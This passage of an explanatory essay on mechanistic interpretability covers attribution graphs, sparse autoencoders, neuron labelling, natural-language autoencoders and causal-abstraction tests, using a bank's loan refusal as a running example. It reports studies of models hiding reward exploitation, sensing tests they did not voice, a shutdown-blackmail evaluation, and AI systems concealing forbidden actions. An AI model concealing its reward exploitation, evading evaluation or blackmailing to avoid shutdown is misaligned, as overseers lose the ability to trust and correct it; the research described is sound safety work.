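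The "correct answer" features were still more active on the right option in about 93% of cases, so the statement does not seem to have changed which answer the model represented as true. The attention heads often attended more to the wrong option, which rules out the possibility that they selected the right one and a later layer reversed the choice.

The researchers then found a feature they call "refuse and redirect", which is normally active when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. Turning down this one feature restored accuracy to 93%. They got the same result when they changed only its effect on the queries of some attention heads in the middle layers.

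This feature interacts with features for harmful phrases, and together they lower the attention to those phrases. It hardly interacts with the "correct answer" features. In one typical head, its interaction with the harmful-phrase features was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for random pairs of features. This interaction can reduce attention to the right option so much that the model chooses the wrong one.

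If this account is complete, turning down the harm feature on the right option should also restore the right answer, but it did not do so consistently. Making the wrong option look more harmful raised accuracy to 81%. The researchers suggest that the model may detect harm in many layers at once. They also found that error terms interact with the refusal feature in ways they don't yet understand. The experiment is strong evidence that the refusal feature contributes to the wrong answers, but weaker evidence of exactly how it does so. Anthropic presents the findings as preliminary.

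Even a complete trace would not justify giving a false answer. A model can have a good reason to withhold information from someone who plans to cause harm, but a false answer also misleads anyone whose intentions the model has misjudged. An open refusal would withhold the information without misleading anyone.

### What it would take to trace 300 tokens

Suppose the bank wants a graph for every token of a 300-token refusal letter. Anthropic says a person needs a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words. At three hours per token, the letter would take 900 hours, or more than 22 working weeks. If a quarter of the graphs were satisfying, as they were for Lindsey and colleagues, the bank would have an explanation for only about 75 of the 300 tokens.

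This is a rough estimate. Analysts could reuse labels from one token to the next, and many tokens, such as the "to" in "unable to", would need little attention. But a loan application is much longer than the prompts Anthropic based its figure on.

The computing is the easier part. Finding the links into a feature takes one backward pass through the model. If the 500-token application and the letter together span 800 positions, and each position has 235 active features, as in Claude 3.5 Haiku, finding all the links takes about 188,000 passes. Activations at earlier positions don't change as the letter grows, so the software can reuse the links between them. It can also save passes by starting from the output and following only the most influential nodes. The bank would also need a transcoder for its model. For Google's Gemma 2 9B, Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one would take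 about 3,844 hours on a single H100, a chip used in data centers.

All 300 graphs together would not explain the refusal, because each one is computed with the previous tokens held fixed, and the first word, "Unfortunately", had already almost completely determined the outcome.

The bank would do better to find the few tokens at which the probability of a refusal changes most and trace only those. For this letter, it could trace "Unfortunately" and the alternative "We". The graphs might show which features of the application raised either logit, but not the random draw that selected the token. This is about a day's work, and judging by past experience, each graph has about a one in four chance of giving a satisfying answer.

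If the model also wrote reasoning before the letter, the bank would have to search that text for such tokens too. Anthropic says tracing the thousands of words in modern models' reasoning will require better methods, and perhaps AI help to interpret the results.

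## What the nodes of a trace should be

Each node in a trace of a model's computation has a unit, the piece of the computation it stands for, and a label, which describes in words what that piece represents. Either can be wrong. The label was wrong when the column marked "applicant's debts" contained the debts of her whole household. If the bank's program had added her debts to her age and tested the sum, "debts plus age" would have been an accurate label, but the unit would have been a poor one because nobody could say what the sum meant.

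### How a unit gets its label

To label a unit, researchers run the model on a large collection of text and record how active the unit is at each token. They then read the passages where it is most active and look for what these have in common. A large model has millions of units, so researchers often use another language model for this step. To score the label, they have a model predict from the label alone where the unit will be active in new passages, then compare the predictions with the real activations.

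The result depends on which passages they choose. Suppose a unit is active in 1,000 passages:

| Activation | Passages | Passages about overdue debts |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 50 | 50 |
| Medium | 250 | 100 |
| Weak | 700 | 90 |

The label "overdue debts" fits all 50 of the passages that activate the unit most strongly, so someone who reads only those passages will choose it. But it fits only 240 of the 1,000 passages, and only 13% of those that activate the unit weakly. If the unit is weakly active on a loan application, the application probably doesn't mention overdue debts.

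A weak activation can still matter. In an attribution graph, a link's strength is the source's activation times a weight, so an activation of 0.2 with a weight of 5 contributes as much as an activation of 2 with a weight of 0.5. A unit can also be inactive when its concept is present. If the collection contains 2,000 passages about overdue debts and the unit is active in only 240 of them, we can infer little about an applicant's debts from its inactivity on their application.

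Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how a feature that researchers had labeled "God" could turn out to respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to God.

Activating passages also show only what comes before or around a unit's activity, not what the unit does next. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Nick Cammarata, 2026) describes a neuron that responded to the Titanic and seemed to have several unrelated functions. Closer inspection showed that it was often detecting that the word "boat" was about to appear. The labeling tool had missed this because it used only earlier text. A decision node's label has to state the unit's effect on later steps, so researchers have to check that effect by changing the unit and observing the output.

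### Why researchers stopped reading single neurons

Neurons are the obvious unit because they are already part of the model. But many neurons seemed to have several unrelated meanings, which researchers call polysemanticity. The best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a combination of neurons. In a simplified example from Astral Codex Ten, neurons 1 and 2 together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". Neuron 1 is active for both cats and chairs, so neither label alone describes it.

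Three neurons form only three pairs, but 100 neurons form 4,950. However, concepts that share neurons can interfere with each other. If a text mentions a cat and a chair, all three neurons are active, just as they would be if it also mentioned bread. *A Technical Primer on Mechanistic Interpretability* explains that a network can avoid most of this interference if its features are rarely active. If each of the three concepts appears independently in 1% of texts, two or more appear together in only about three texts out of 10,000.

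In 2022, Anthropic built small artificial networks in which, according to its *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the origins of polysemanticity could be fully understood. These networks showed that superposition can happen, but not how common it is in large language models. If it is common there, individual neurons are the wrong nodes for a trace, and researchers first have to recover the combinations of neurons.

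### Features from sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover these combinations from a model's activations. It converts an activation vector x into a longer list of feature activations f, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild x from that list:

f = ReLU(W_enc · (x − b) + c)

x̂ = W_dec · f + b

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, b and c are vectors of constants, and each column of W_dec is the direction that one feature adds to the reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts all of these to minimize

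Σ (x − x̂)² + λ · Σ f

The first term penalizes a bad reconstruction, and the second penalizes activity, so the autoencoder tries to describe each activation with few features. The setting λ determines the balance between them. (A transcoder, by contrast, imitates what an MLP computes.)

This objective doesn't determine how fine the features should be. An autoencoder with room for one feature about debt may learn "debt", while a larger one trained on the same model learns "credit card debt", "student loans" and "mortgage arrears". Researchers call this feature splitting. Neither version is false, but a trace could contain one node or three depending on the autoencoder size the researchers chose.

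Absorption is a more harmful fault. Suppose a model represents a mortgage as the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for debt and one for housing. The activity penalty is 1 + 1 = 2 if debt and housing have separate features, but √2, or about 1.4, if a single "mortgage" feature points along the sum. Training therefore favors the single feature, and the general "debt" feature stays off whenever a mortgage appears. An auditor who searched the trace for "debt" would conclude that debt played no part.

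Different teams that mapped the same model also got different results, according to Astral Codex Ten. These differences matter unless one map can be converted into the other, as miles can be converted into kilometers. If the "debt" feature covers mortgages in one map but not in the other, a refused applicant would get a different explanation of what affected the decision depending on which map was used.

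The reconstruction is imperfect too, so a trace made of these features has unlabeled remainders, like the error terms in attribution graphs.

Features have also generally failed to beat simpler methods at practical tasks such as lie detection, according to Astral Codex Ten. One such method is the probe, which may be all an auditor needs if she already knows what she is looking for.

### Back to the neurons

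Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, question the belief that a trace made of neurons would need far more nodes than one made of learned features. They tested this on verb agreement with Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". A circuit here means a chosen set of units, and the test has four steps:

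1. Score every neuron by its estimated effect on the gap between the logits for "are" and "is".
2. Keep the neurons with the highest scores.
3. Replace all the others with their average activations and measure the gap again.
4. Do the reverse, replacing only the chosen neurons.

They convert the result of the third step into a score:

faithfulness = (gap with only the circuit − gap with nothing) / (gap in the full model − gap with nothing)

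"Nothing" means that every neuron has its average value. If the gap is 4.0 in the full model, 0 with nothing and 3.8 with only the circuit, the score is 0.95. The fourth step uses the same formula with the circuit's neurons averaged out. A score near zero is best there, because it means that the rest of the model can't produce the gap without the circuit. Faithfulness in this sense concerns outputs, so it corresponds to what Gauderis and colleagues call behavioral faithfulness.

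About 200 neurons were enough for almost perfect scores on both tests. The model has about 459,000 neurons at each token position. A circuit made of autoencoder features needs about as many units as the neuron circuit. Neurons looked much worse in earlier comparisons because those used each MLP's output, where the second matrix has already mixed the neurons together. Measuring the neurons before this mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A scoring method that needs one backward pass instead of ten closed the rest of the gap between neurons and autoencoder features.

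Arora and colleagues also repeated the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found small sets of neurons for steps such as getting from a city to its state, and could change the answer by steering them. Because neurons are parts of the original model, a circuit made of them doesn't require training an extra network and has no error left over from approximating the model.

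This is good evidence that some decisions can be broken down into a manageable number of neurons. Verb agreement is a favorable case, though, because the sentences follow templates and the score only measures the choice between two verb forms. A small circuit also doesn't guarantee readable nodes, because a circuit of 200 neurons would still pass both tests if each neuron responded to five unrelated things.

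### One main job per neuron?

Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, argues that most neurons are readable. In an October 2026 essay, he estimates that about 90% of the neuron poles in Alibaba's Qwen3-32B do mainly one thing, though many of them also respond to a few closely related things. About 7% do two related things, and people do not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. A pole is presumably one of a neuron's two signs. In models of this design, a neuron's value can be positive or negative, and the two signs push the residual stream in opposite directions. The same neuron could respond to formal writing when positive and to recipes when negative. Counting its poles separately would split it into two units that are each easier to understand.

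In 2023, Anthropic had a person rate the neurons of a small one-layer model. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started that year found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

He attributes the change partly to better tools and partly to a different idea of what a neuron does, which he calls recursive generalization. A neuron starts with one job and develops related ones from it. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think it combined unrelated things. Excerpts reproduced on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, describe another neuron that responded to "pr" but also to encoded web addresses and some Bengali. When decoded and translated, these turned out to involve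 "pr" as well.

Cammarata also reinterprets the cat and car neuron, which he now thinks detects a V shape. He had helped present a circuit in the same image model, InceptionV1, as the original example of superposition. The circuit seemed to store a car in a combination of dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. He now says no later neuron uses that combination.

Cammarata's experiments with image models test the two explanations more directly. If superposition is the right explanation, a network with too few neurons should pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron. Cammarata trained improved versions of InceptionV1 that differed in size by up to a factor of 300, and found that neurons in the smaller networks covered broader concepts instead. For example, a smaller network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while the larger networks had separate neurons for specific cars.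 Changing the architecture, but not the model's size or training data, raised the share of easily interpretable neurons in the last layer from almost none to 99–100%. This is a strong point against the original example, but an image classifier has far less to represent than a language model.

He calls the essay informal, the audits preliminary, and the 90% a rough indication of the state of a network. The figure depends on the threshold for weak activations, the layer, and what counts as "one thing". For example, a neuron that responds mainly to Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him, and a rater could call this one job or several. In small samples that he examined more closely, he estimates that about 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures when only strong activations are counted.

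Reactions to the essay differed sharply. Dean Ball of OpenAI suggested that the day it was published might be one of the most important in the history of deep learning. Evžen Wybitul said that people outside interpretability were celebrating while interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao, thought the work was merely fine. Mowshowitz, who quotes both, considers the essay a solid contribution that is overstated in places. He points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures in the reported rise are not directly comparable, and he doesn't think the essay shows that researchers will soon solve interpretability.

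This method of explanation is also open to doubt, because an ingenious reader can find a theme in almost any collection of passages, and Cammarata proposed "V shape" after seeing the images. He has a reasonable defense in cases like the Bengali text, where the explanation led to a fact he could check. For other neurons, the best defense would be to fix a label in advance and show that it predicts the neuron's activity on new texts, including its weak activity.

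Even if the estimate is right, a trace would still have gaps. If it held for a circuit of 200 neurons like those in the verb experiment, about 14 would have two jobs and four to eight would have no known meaning. A single job can also be too broad. Suppose a neuron responds to unpaid bills and, by extension, to people who write about them. That would make sense as one concept, but a journalist who applied for a loan would want to know which of the two had activated the neuron.

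### Descriptions in words

A neuron or a feature usually gets a label of a few words, which applies to every text. A different approach describes each activation separately, in sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, do this with two copies of the model under study:

1. The activation verbalizer receives the activation vector at one layer and one position, in place of a token in its prompt, and writes a description of it.
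2. The activation reconstructor receives only the description and tries to produce the original vector.

Researchers train them together to make the reconstruction as close as possible to the original. In simplified form, they measure success as

variance explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

A reconstructor that always produced the mean activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The versions for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

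The reconstructor can rebuild the activation only if the description contains information about it. But training could produce a private code shared by the two copies, so this objective doesn't require the text to be readable or true. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the passages that produced the activations, so that they would start with readable text. In some early runs without this step, the descriptions became garbled even as the reconstructions improved.

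To look for a hidden code, the researchers reworded the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

They also edited descriptions to change the model's behavior. In one test, the prompt asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one activation, reconstructed an activation from each version, and steered the model along the difference. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, while steering in a random direction had less effect. The edit did not specify which number to write, so this is evidence that the description had captured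 something the model used. But the original behavior was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

### Finding suspicion that the model did not express

Anthropic used these descriptions in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. One simulated test checks whether the model will blackmail an engineer named Kyle after learning that he plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In the example that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give, the model didn't blackmail him, and its reasoning never mentioned a test. But one description of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

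No one can observe directly whether the model suspected a test, so the researchers checked whether the descriptions changed when the suspicion ought to change. For each conversation, they took 50 random tokens from the responses and counted the conversation as "aware" if at least one description referred to a test. They made three comparisons:

- They compared tests with real use. Only two of 50 coding conversations from real use counted as aware, and both were about designing tests. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never voiced any suspicion.
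- They steered the model toward or away from a representation of being tested. On all six evaluations in this experiment, the measured awareness rose or fell accordingly.
- They rewrote test questions to look more like real requests. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11 evaluations, although several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

Together these are fairly strong evidence that the descriptions track suspicion to some degree. The percentages are much less informative. Suppose one description in 1,000 mentions a test by mistake. With 50 descriptions per conversation, about 5% of conversations would count as aware, and with 500 descriptions about 39% would. On the blackmail test, the measure found less awareness than appeared openly in the model's responses, apparently because the 50 tokens often missed the relevant part of a long response. The researchers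 therefore recommend using the measure only to compare conditions.

### False statements in the descriptions

The descriptions often contain false claims. For example, the verbalizer described a text about Korean historical records as mentioning the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", a source that doesn't appear in it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model extract claims about the text from many descriptions and check them. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and even false claims were usually related to the subject. Further training didn't reduce the rate of false claims.

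Two signs helped separate true claims from false ones. True claims were more likely to recur in the descriptions of neighboring tokens. Deleting a true claim also harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, although this second sign was too noisy for judging individual claims.

These checks cover claims about the text, which anyone can read. An auditor can't use them to check the claims she most wants, about what the model suspected or intended. A claim might also recur across tokens because the verbalizer makes the same wrong guess each time.

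The verbalizer is a language model, so it can infer things that the activation doesn't contain. This matters in another of the researchers' experiments, in which an AI agent investigated the model, mentioned earlier, that was trained to exploit biases in reward models and conceal this. With the verbalizer's descriptions, the agent could find the root cause without access to the training data, while autoencoder features did not reliably help it. Some descriptions named the invented Oxford study from which the model had learned about the biases.

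But the verbalizer began as a copy of that model, so its weights already contained knowledge of the study. This may not matter to an investigator who wants to know what is wrong with the model, because the knowledge is in the model either way. It does matter in a trace, because a mention of the study is a possible step toward the answer only if it came from the activation, and it might have come from the verbalizer's weights instead. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* similarly objects that nobody can tell which part of an activation produced a description.

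An omission can also mislead. If the variance explained is 0.7, the reconstruction misses 30% of the variation in the activations. The measure doesn't account for how much that variation affects the answer, so the missing part could include a small difference, due to a postcode, that decides whether the bank refuses the loan. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also raise the possibility that a model can't put some of its information into words, such as a hidden trigger that someone trained into it.

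The method also takes a lot of computation. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing all 800 positions of the bank's application and letter at one layer would take about 400,000. Even then, the bank would have descriptions of points in the computation, with no links between them. The researchers say the method can't currently show what algorithm a model follows or how its representations combine from one layer to the next. They use it to form hypotheses, which they then test with other methods.

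### Reading out words with a fixed calculation

A more constrained verbalizer could add less that isn't in the activation. Anthropic's July 2026 research on verbalizable representations (those a model can put into words) introduced such a tool, the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of gradients showing how much each number in one vector would change if each number in another changed slightly. Anthropic averages these tables over many positions in many texts to get one matrix per layer. Multiplying an activation by its layer's matrix gives a readout in tokens. On the prompt about Dallas, for example, a good readout from a middle layer would include "Texas".

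Some positions have very noisy gradients, which distort the average. An improved version from October 2026, the J++ lens, sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, calculates a matrix for each cluster, and combines the matrices using learned weights that mostly discard the bad clusters. In Anthropic's tests, it more reliably revealed the intermediate results that a model used in its reasoning. Anthropic calls this result preliminary.

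Because the lens is a fixed multiplication, it can't invent an explanation of the activation or draw on a second model's knowledge. But it also can't produce a sentence showing how concepts relate. A readout with "debt" and "refuse" could mean "refuse because of the debt" or "the debt is no reason to refuse", which is the problem Chalmers raised about features for killing and humans. So the researcher has to choose between units whose labels leave out these relations and units whose labels may add things that aren't in the activation.

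### Whether a complete decomposition is attainable

For years, the field's most ambitious goal was to divide a whole model into readable parts and explain how they interact. Those parts would be the nodes of any trace. Two leading laboratories have since moved away from this goal.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that their team at Google DeepMind had shifted from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems that matter directly for the safety of advanced AI. They measure progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for a safety goal. They advise other researchers to try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probes or reading the chain of thought, and to design new ones only when these fail. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda, who leads the team, cites Anthropic's work on a Claude Sonnet model's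 awareness of being tested, where simple steering worked better than complex methods.

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in July 2025, describes the more modest hope as detecting 90% of the concepts a model uses 90% of the time, with other methods to fill the gaps. Taken literally, that gives an 81% chance (0.9 × 0.9) of detecting any one concept. This could be very useful for monitoring, where a warning sign may show up many times. But if a loan refusal depends on three concepts and the chances are independent, a trace would contain all three only 53% of the time.

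Anthropic followed a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that his team had long focused mainly on understanding models fully by decomposing them. It now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models' outputs and written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Another reason is that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and researchers need to find out why.

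These reasons concern urgency, and would apply even if a complete decomposition were possible in ten years. The laboratories' decisions are therefore evidence of what their researchers expect to be useful soon, but only weak evidence of what is possible. A critic could add that the decisions may be partly self-fulfilling. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that if every method has to beat a simple baseline on a practical task, methods will survive by passing that test, whether or not they produce understanding.

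Cammarata is optimistic because he thinks understanding accumulates. Each explained neuron limits what its neighbors can mean, as in a crossword, so explaining the whole network might be easier than explaining only a part of interest. Larger models also have narrower neurons, which are easier to recognize. He also suggests that this might be most of what interpretability needs, but calls that claim highly speculative.

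Ball takes the possibility seriously in *The Beauty of Something Grown*, but writes that Cammarata may well be wrong about the finding or about what it means. He also quotes Chris Olah of Anthropic, who has said that much of what happens in neural networks may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

The size of the task gives some support to both sides. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, or 3.3 million poles if each neuron has two. AI agents could plausibly write and test that many labels, which would have been infeasible for people. But 2–4% of 3.3 million is between 66,000 and 131,000 poles without a known meaning, and their share of the influence on a particular answer could be larger or smaller than 2–4%.

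Labeling every neuron would not solve the problem of the bank's 5,000 small items, because a refusal may depend slightly on thousands of neurons. Someone would have to group the neurons into larger steps and label each group.

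## Testing whether an internal trace is the right one

Grouping a model's neurons or features into a few labeled steps gives a short account of its computation, but the model may not follow those steps. Under the theory of causal abstraction, such an account is right only if changing one of its steps leads to the same output as making the matching change inside the model. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out the theory formally.

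### Swapping one stored value

Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c. A researcher thinks that it first works out a + b and then adds c, and that a certain group of neurons holds a + b. She can test this in three steps:

1. She runs the network on a "source" input, (4, 5, 6), and saves the activations of those neurons. If she is right, they represent 9.
2. She runs it on a "base" input, (1, 2, 3), but overwrites the same neurons with the saved activations.
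3. She compares the output with her account's prediction, which is 9 + 3 = 12.

This is an interchange intervention. An output of 6, the sum of the base input, would mean that the neurons had no effect, while 15 would mean that they carried the whole answer. The experiment is a stricter form of patching, because the output has to equal a value stated in advance. Replacing Texas features with California features in Claude 3.5 Haiku was a similar test, since only "Sacramento" would have confirmed the account.

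One pair of inputs is not enough. If the neurons held b + c, the saved value would be 11 and the network would output 1 + 11, which is also 12. Each source number is 3 larger than its counterpart in the base, so replacing any two base numbers with their source counterparts adds 6 to the sum. With (4, 5, 7) as the source, her account still predicts 12, but the network would output 13 if the neurons held b + c.

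Researchers therefore test many pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, which *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) defines as the proportion of swaps for which the account and the network produce the same output. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes an account with 100% accuracy as an exact abstraction of the network, and one with lower accuracy as an approximate abstraction. Researchers usually estimate the accuracy from a sample, because even a task with three one-digit numbers as input has a million possible pairs of base and source.

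A value may also be spread over several neurons. Suppose one neuron holds (a + b) + 3c, another holds (a + b) − c, and the network outputs their average. The neurons hold 12 and 0 on the base input, and 27 and 3 on the source input. Copying only the first neuron from the source gives an output of 13.5, and copying only the second gives 7.5. To change a + b alone, the researcher can calculate a + b and c from the two neurons, replace a + b with its source value, and convert back to neuron values. The neurons then hold 18 and 6, and the network outputs 12.

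An alignment map is the formula that converts neurons into the account's variables. Nobody can guess this formula for a real model, so distributed alignment search trains the map until the swaps have the predicted effects. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) credits Wu and colleagues (2023) with making this practical for large language models.

### Disturbing a graph and its model in the same way

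An attribution graph describes a replacement model that researchers have corrected to match the original model's output on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues call this replacement model mechanistically faithful to the extent that it responds to disturbances as the original does. They compare the corrected model to a tangent line, which matches a curve at one point but may diverge from it on either side.

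Whether a model uses a mechanism is a separate question from whether the mechanism is necessary, because a model can use a route it could have managed without. In the graph for the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one route runs from "plays" and "sport" and favors sports in general, while another runs from the name and favors basketball. Suppressing the features at the start of either route had a large effect on the logit for "basketball" but a smaller effect on the features of the other route, as expected if the two routes run in parallel.

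The graphs were better at predicting how removing a feature would affect the output than two simpler measures, the feature's direct link to the output and its activity level. The researchers also disturbed the whole corrected model and the original in the same way. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. A predicted change of the right size but 37 degrees off in direction would produce both figures.

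Over further layers, the direction of the predicted change gradually became less accurate. Its size could become very wrong, more so with larger transcoders, even though these imitate the original model's MLPs better. The researchers suspect that the frozen rescaling steps cause this. In the original model, a disturbance that lengthens an activation vector also increases the number the vector is divided by, which dampens the effect, but in the corrected replacement that number stays fixed.

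### Backups and dormant pathways

When name movers in GPT-2 small were ablated, backups took over. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* works through the smallest possible case of this problem, which also applies to the bank. Suppose two parts of the bank's model, A and B, each switch on when an applicant's debts are high, and the model refuses the loan if either is on.

A researcher who believes that A does the work switches off B, finds that every decision stays the same, and concludes that A is the whole circuit. A colleague who believes in B can switch off A and reach the opposite conclusion. Preferring the simpler account doesn't settle it, since the two are equally simple. Changing each part separately does, if the researchers check every result against every account:

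| Test | What the model does | "Only A matters" | "Only B matters" | "Either is enough" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High debts, A off | Refuses | Predicts a loan | Predicts refusal | Predicts refusal |
| High debts, B off | Refuses | Predicts refusal | Predicts a loan | Predicts refusal |
| Low debts, A on | Refuses | Predicts refusal | Predicts a loan | Predicts refusal |
| Low debts, B on | Refuses | Predicts a loan | Predicts refusal | Predicts refusal |

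Only the account with both parts is right in every row. Switching a part on for an applicant with low debts is in effect an interchange intervention, which is one reason to prefer such swaps to deletions. But in this example the researchers already know which parts to test. Backups in a large network may become active only on some inputs, and finding the interventions that reveal them is still an open problem.

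An intervention may also activate a pathway that was dormant in the original run, so that the explanation misrepresents the mechanism. Makelov and colleagues (2023) warned of this, according to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025).

Suppose the bank's model contains two numbers. The first is 1 for applicants with high debts and 0 for everyone else, but no later layer uses it. The second causes a refusal whenever it exceeds 0.2, but it is 0 for every real applicant. A researcher takes a low-debt applicant, whose numbers are (0, 0), and a high-debt applicant, whose numbers are (1, 0). She patches the average of the high-debt applicant's two numbers into the low-debt applicant and leaves the difference between the low-debt applicant's numbers at 0. The low-debt applicant's numbers become (0.5, 0.5), and the model refuses the loan.

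In a normal run, the first number has no effect and the second never changes, even though the average seems to be where the model stores "high debts" and acts on it. The researcher could discover this by patching each number separately, which changes nothing, or by noticing that no real applicant produces (0.5, 0.5).

Wu and colleagues (2024) replied to Makelov's group partly by arguing that explanations found by alignment search still let people predict and control a model. That is a fair defense for an engineer who wants to steer the model, but it doesn't help an applicant who wants to know why the unaltered model refused her.

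### Scores that depend on the deletion, and information nobody uses

To test whether a circuit is sufficient, researchers delete everything outside it, and they have to choose what values to put in its place. Suppose the bank's model refuses a loan when its internal contributions total more than 6. For one applicant, the circuit contributes 4 and everything else contributes 3.5, so the model refuses. If a researcher sets everything else to zero, the total is 4 and the circuit fails the test. If she uses the average over all applicants, say 3, the total is 7 and the circuit passes. If she uses the values from one other applicant, say 1, the total is 5 and the circuit fails again.

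Miller and colleagues (2024) found that the same circuit's score changes with the deletion method, so a score means little unless the researcher also names the method and tries others.

A probe reads information from a model's activations without deleting anything, but information can be present without having any effect. If a loan application contains a postcode, a probe can probably detect it in the early layers whether or not it affects the model's decision. The better test is to change the activation to alter the information the probe reads, then see whether the output changes. This test also needs a control, because almost any change to an activation will change the output slightly.

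Eftekharizadeh's experiments on the supposed expert's advice show why the choice of control matters. The direction he identified had a clearly larger effect than a random direction with similar geometry, and many researchers would have considered that comparison sufficient. He found that most of the effect was generic only when he compared it with the effect of a direction fitted to scrambled labels. He counts only the excess over such a control, so if the real direction moves the probability of an answer by 10 points and the scrambled-label direction moves it by 7, at most 3 points are evidence about the expert's choice.

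### Thousands of accounts of one small network

Even without any of these faults, several accounts may pass every test. Méloux and colleagues looked for such accounts in a network small enough to search exhaustively, with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check for "first but not second" and "second but not first" and accept either.

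They first ran every possible sub-network on its own and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that matched the neurons' activations. They found 45,543 such readings, an average of about 536 per circuit.

They then worked in the opposite direction, from two candidate algorithms for computing XOR to the neurons that might hold their intermediate values. They found 159 placements of these values with an interchange accuracy of 100%, including at least one for each algorithm, so two different accounts of the same network passed the interchange test.

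As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of accounts rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement of an algorithm, and none had exactly one reading of a circuit. Most of these counts are too low, because the researchers left out the densest circuits and considered only gates stored in single neurons.

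Some of this variety wouldn't matter to someone who wants a trace. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two different sets of neurons as two incompatible accounts. An applicant would care if only one account included a comparison of her debts with the limit, but she wouldn't care which neurons made it.

It is also unclear how far the result applies to language models. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logic gates at once, the number of accounts fell as they added gates, up to about four. A language model has to fit many tasks into its neurons, which may leave less room for rival accounts of any one task. But language models are also vastly larger, and in a bigger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. The researchers think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale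 has to show why it would, which seems reasonable given the direction of their results.

### When the map does the computing

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, identify a further problem with interchange tests. In the example with three numbers, the alignment map was a simple weighted sum. The definition of causal abstraction permits far more complicated maps, and Sutter and colleagues prove that with no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

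1. The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as texts can.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
4. The algorithm's steps fit into the network in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions help explain why it works. If every input leaves its own pattern of activations, a complex enough map can identify the input and look up the algorithm's intermediate value for it. After a swap, the map needs an activation that leads to the algorithm's answer, and the third assumption guarantees that one exists. The map can then contain all the arithmetic, much as the table program stores its sums in advance.

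These assumptions are plausible for language models. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random starting weights almost certainly satisfy the second, if we ignore rounding. The third may fail in theory for a model with a large vocabulary, but in practice models seem able to produce all their tokens.

The theorem proves only that such a map exists, so the researchers also tried to train some. They used open language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million weights. One task was to complete sentences like the one about Mary and John, and the algorithm's single intermediate value was the order of the names. With a flexible map, interchange accuracy was perfect for models of every size with random weights. These models cannot do the task, so the fifth assumption was false, yet the match still succeeded. On a simpler yes-or-no task, a small network with random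 weights reached an interchange accuracy of more than 80%.

A trained map doesn't always succeed. For the yes-or-no task, an algorithm that only stored the first part of the input scored about 50% with every kind of map. The researchers think their map was too small to extract it.

### Three replies to the rival accounts

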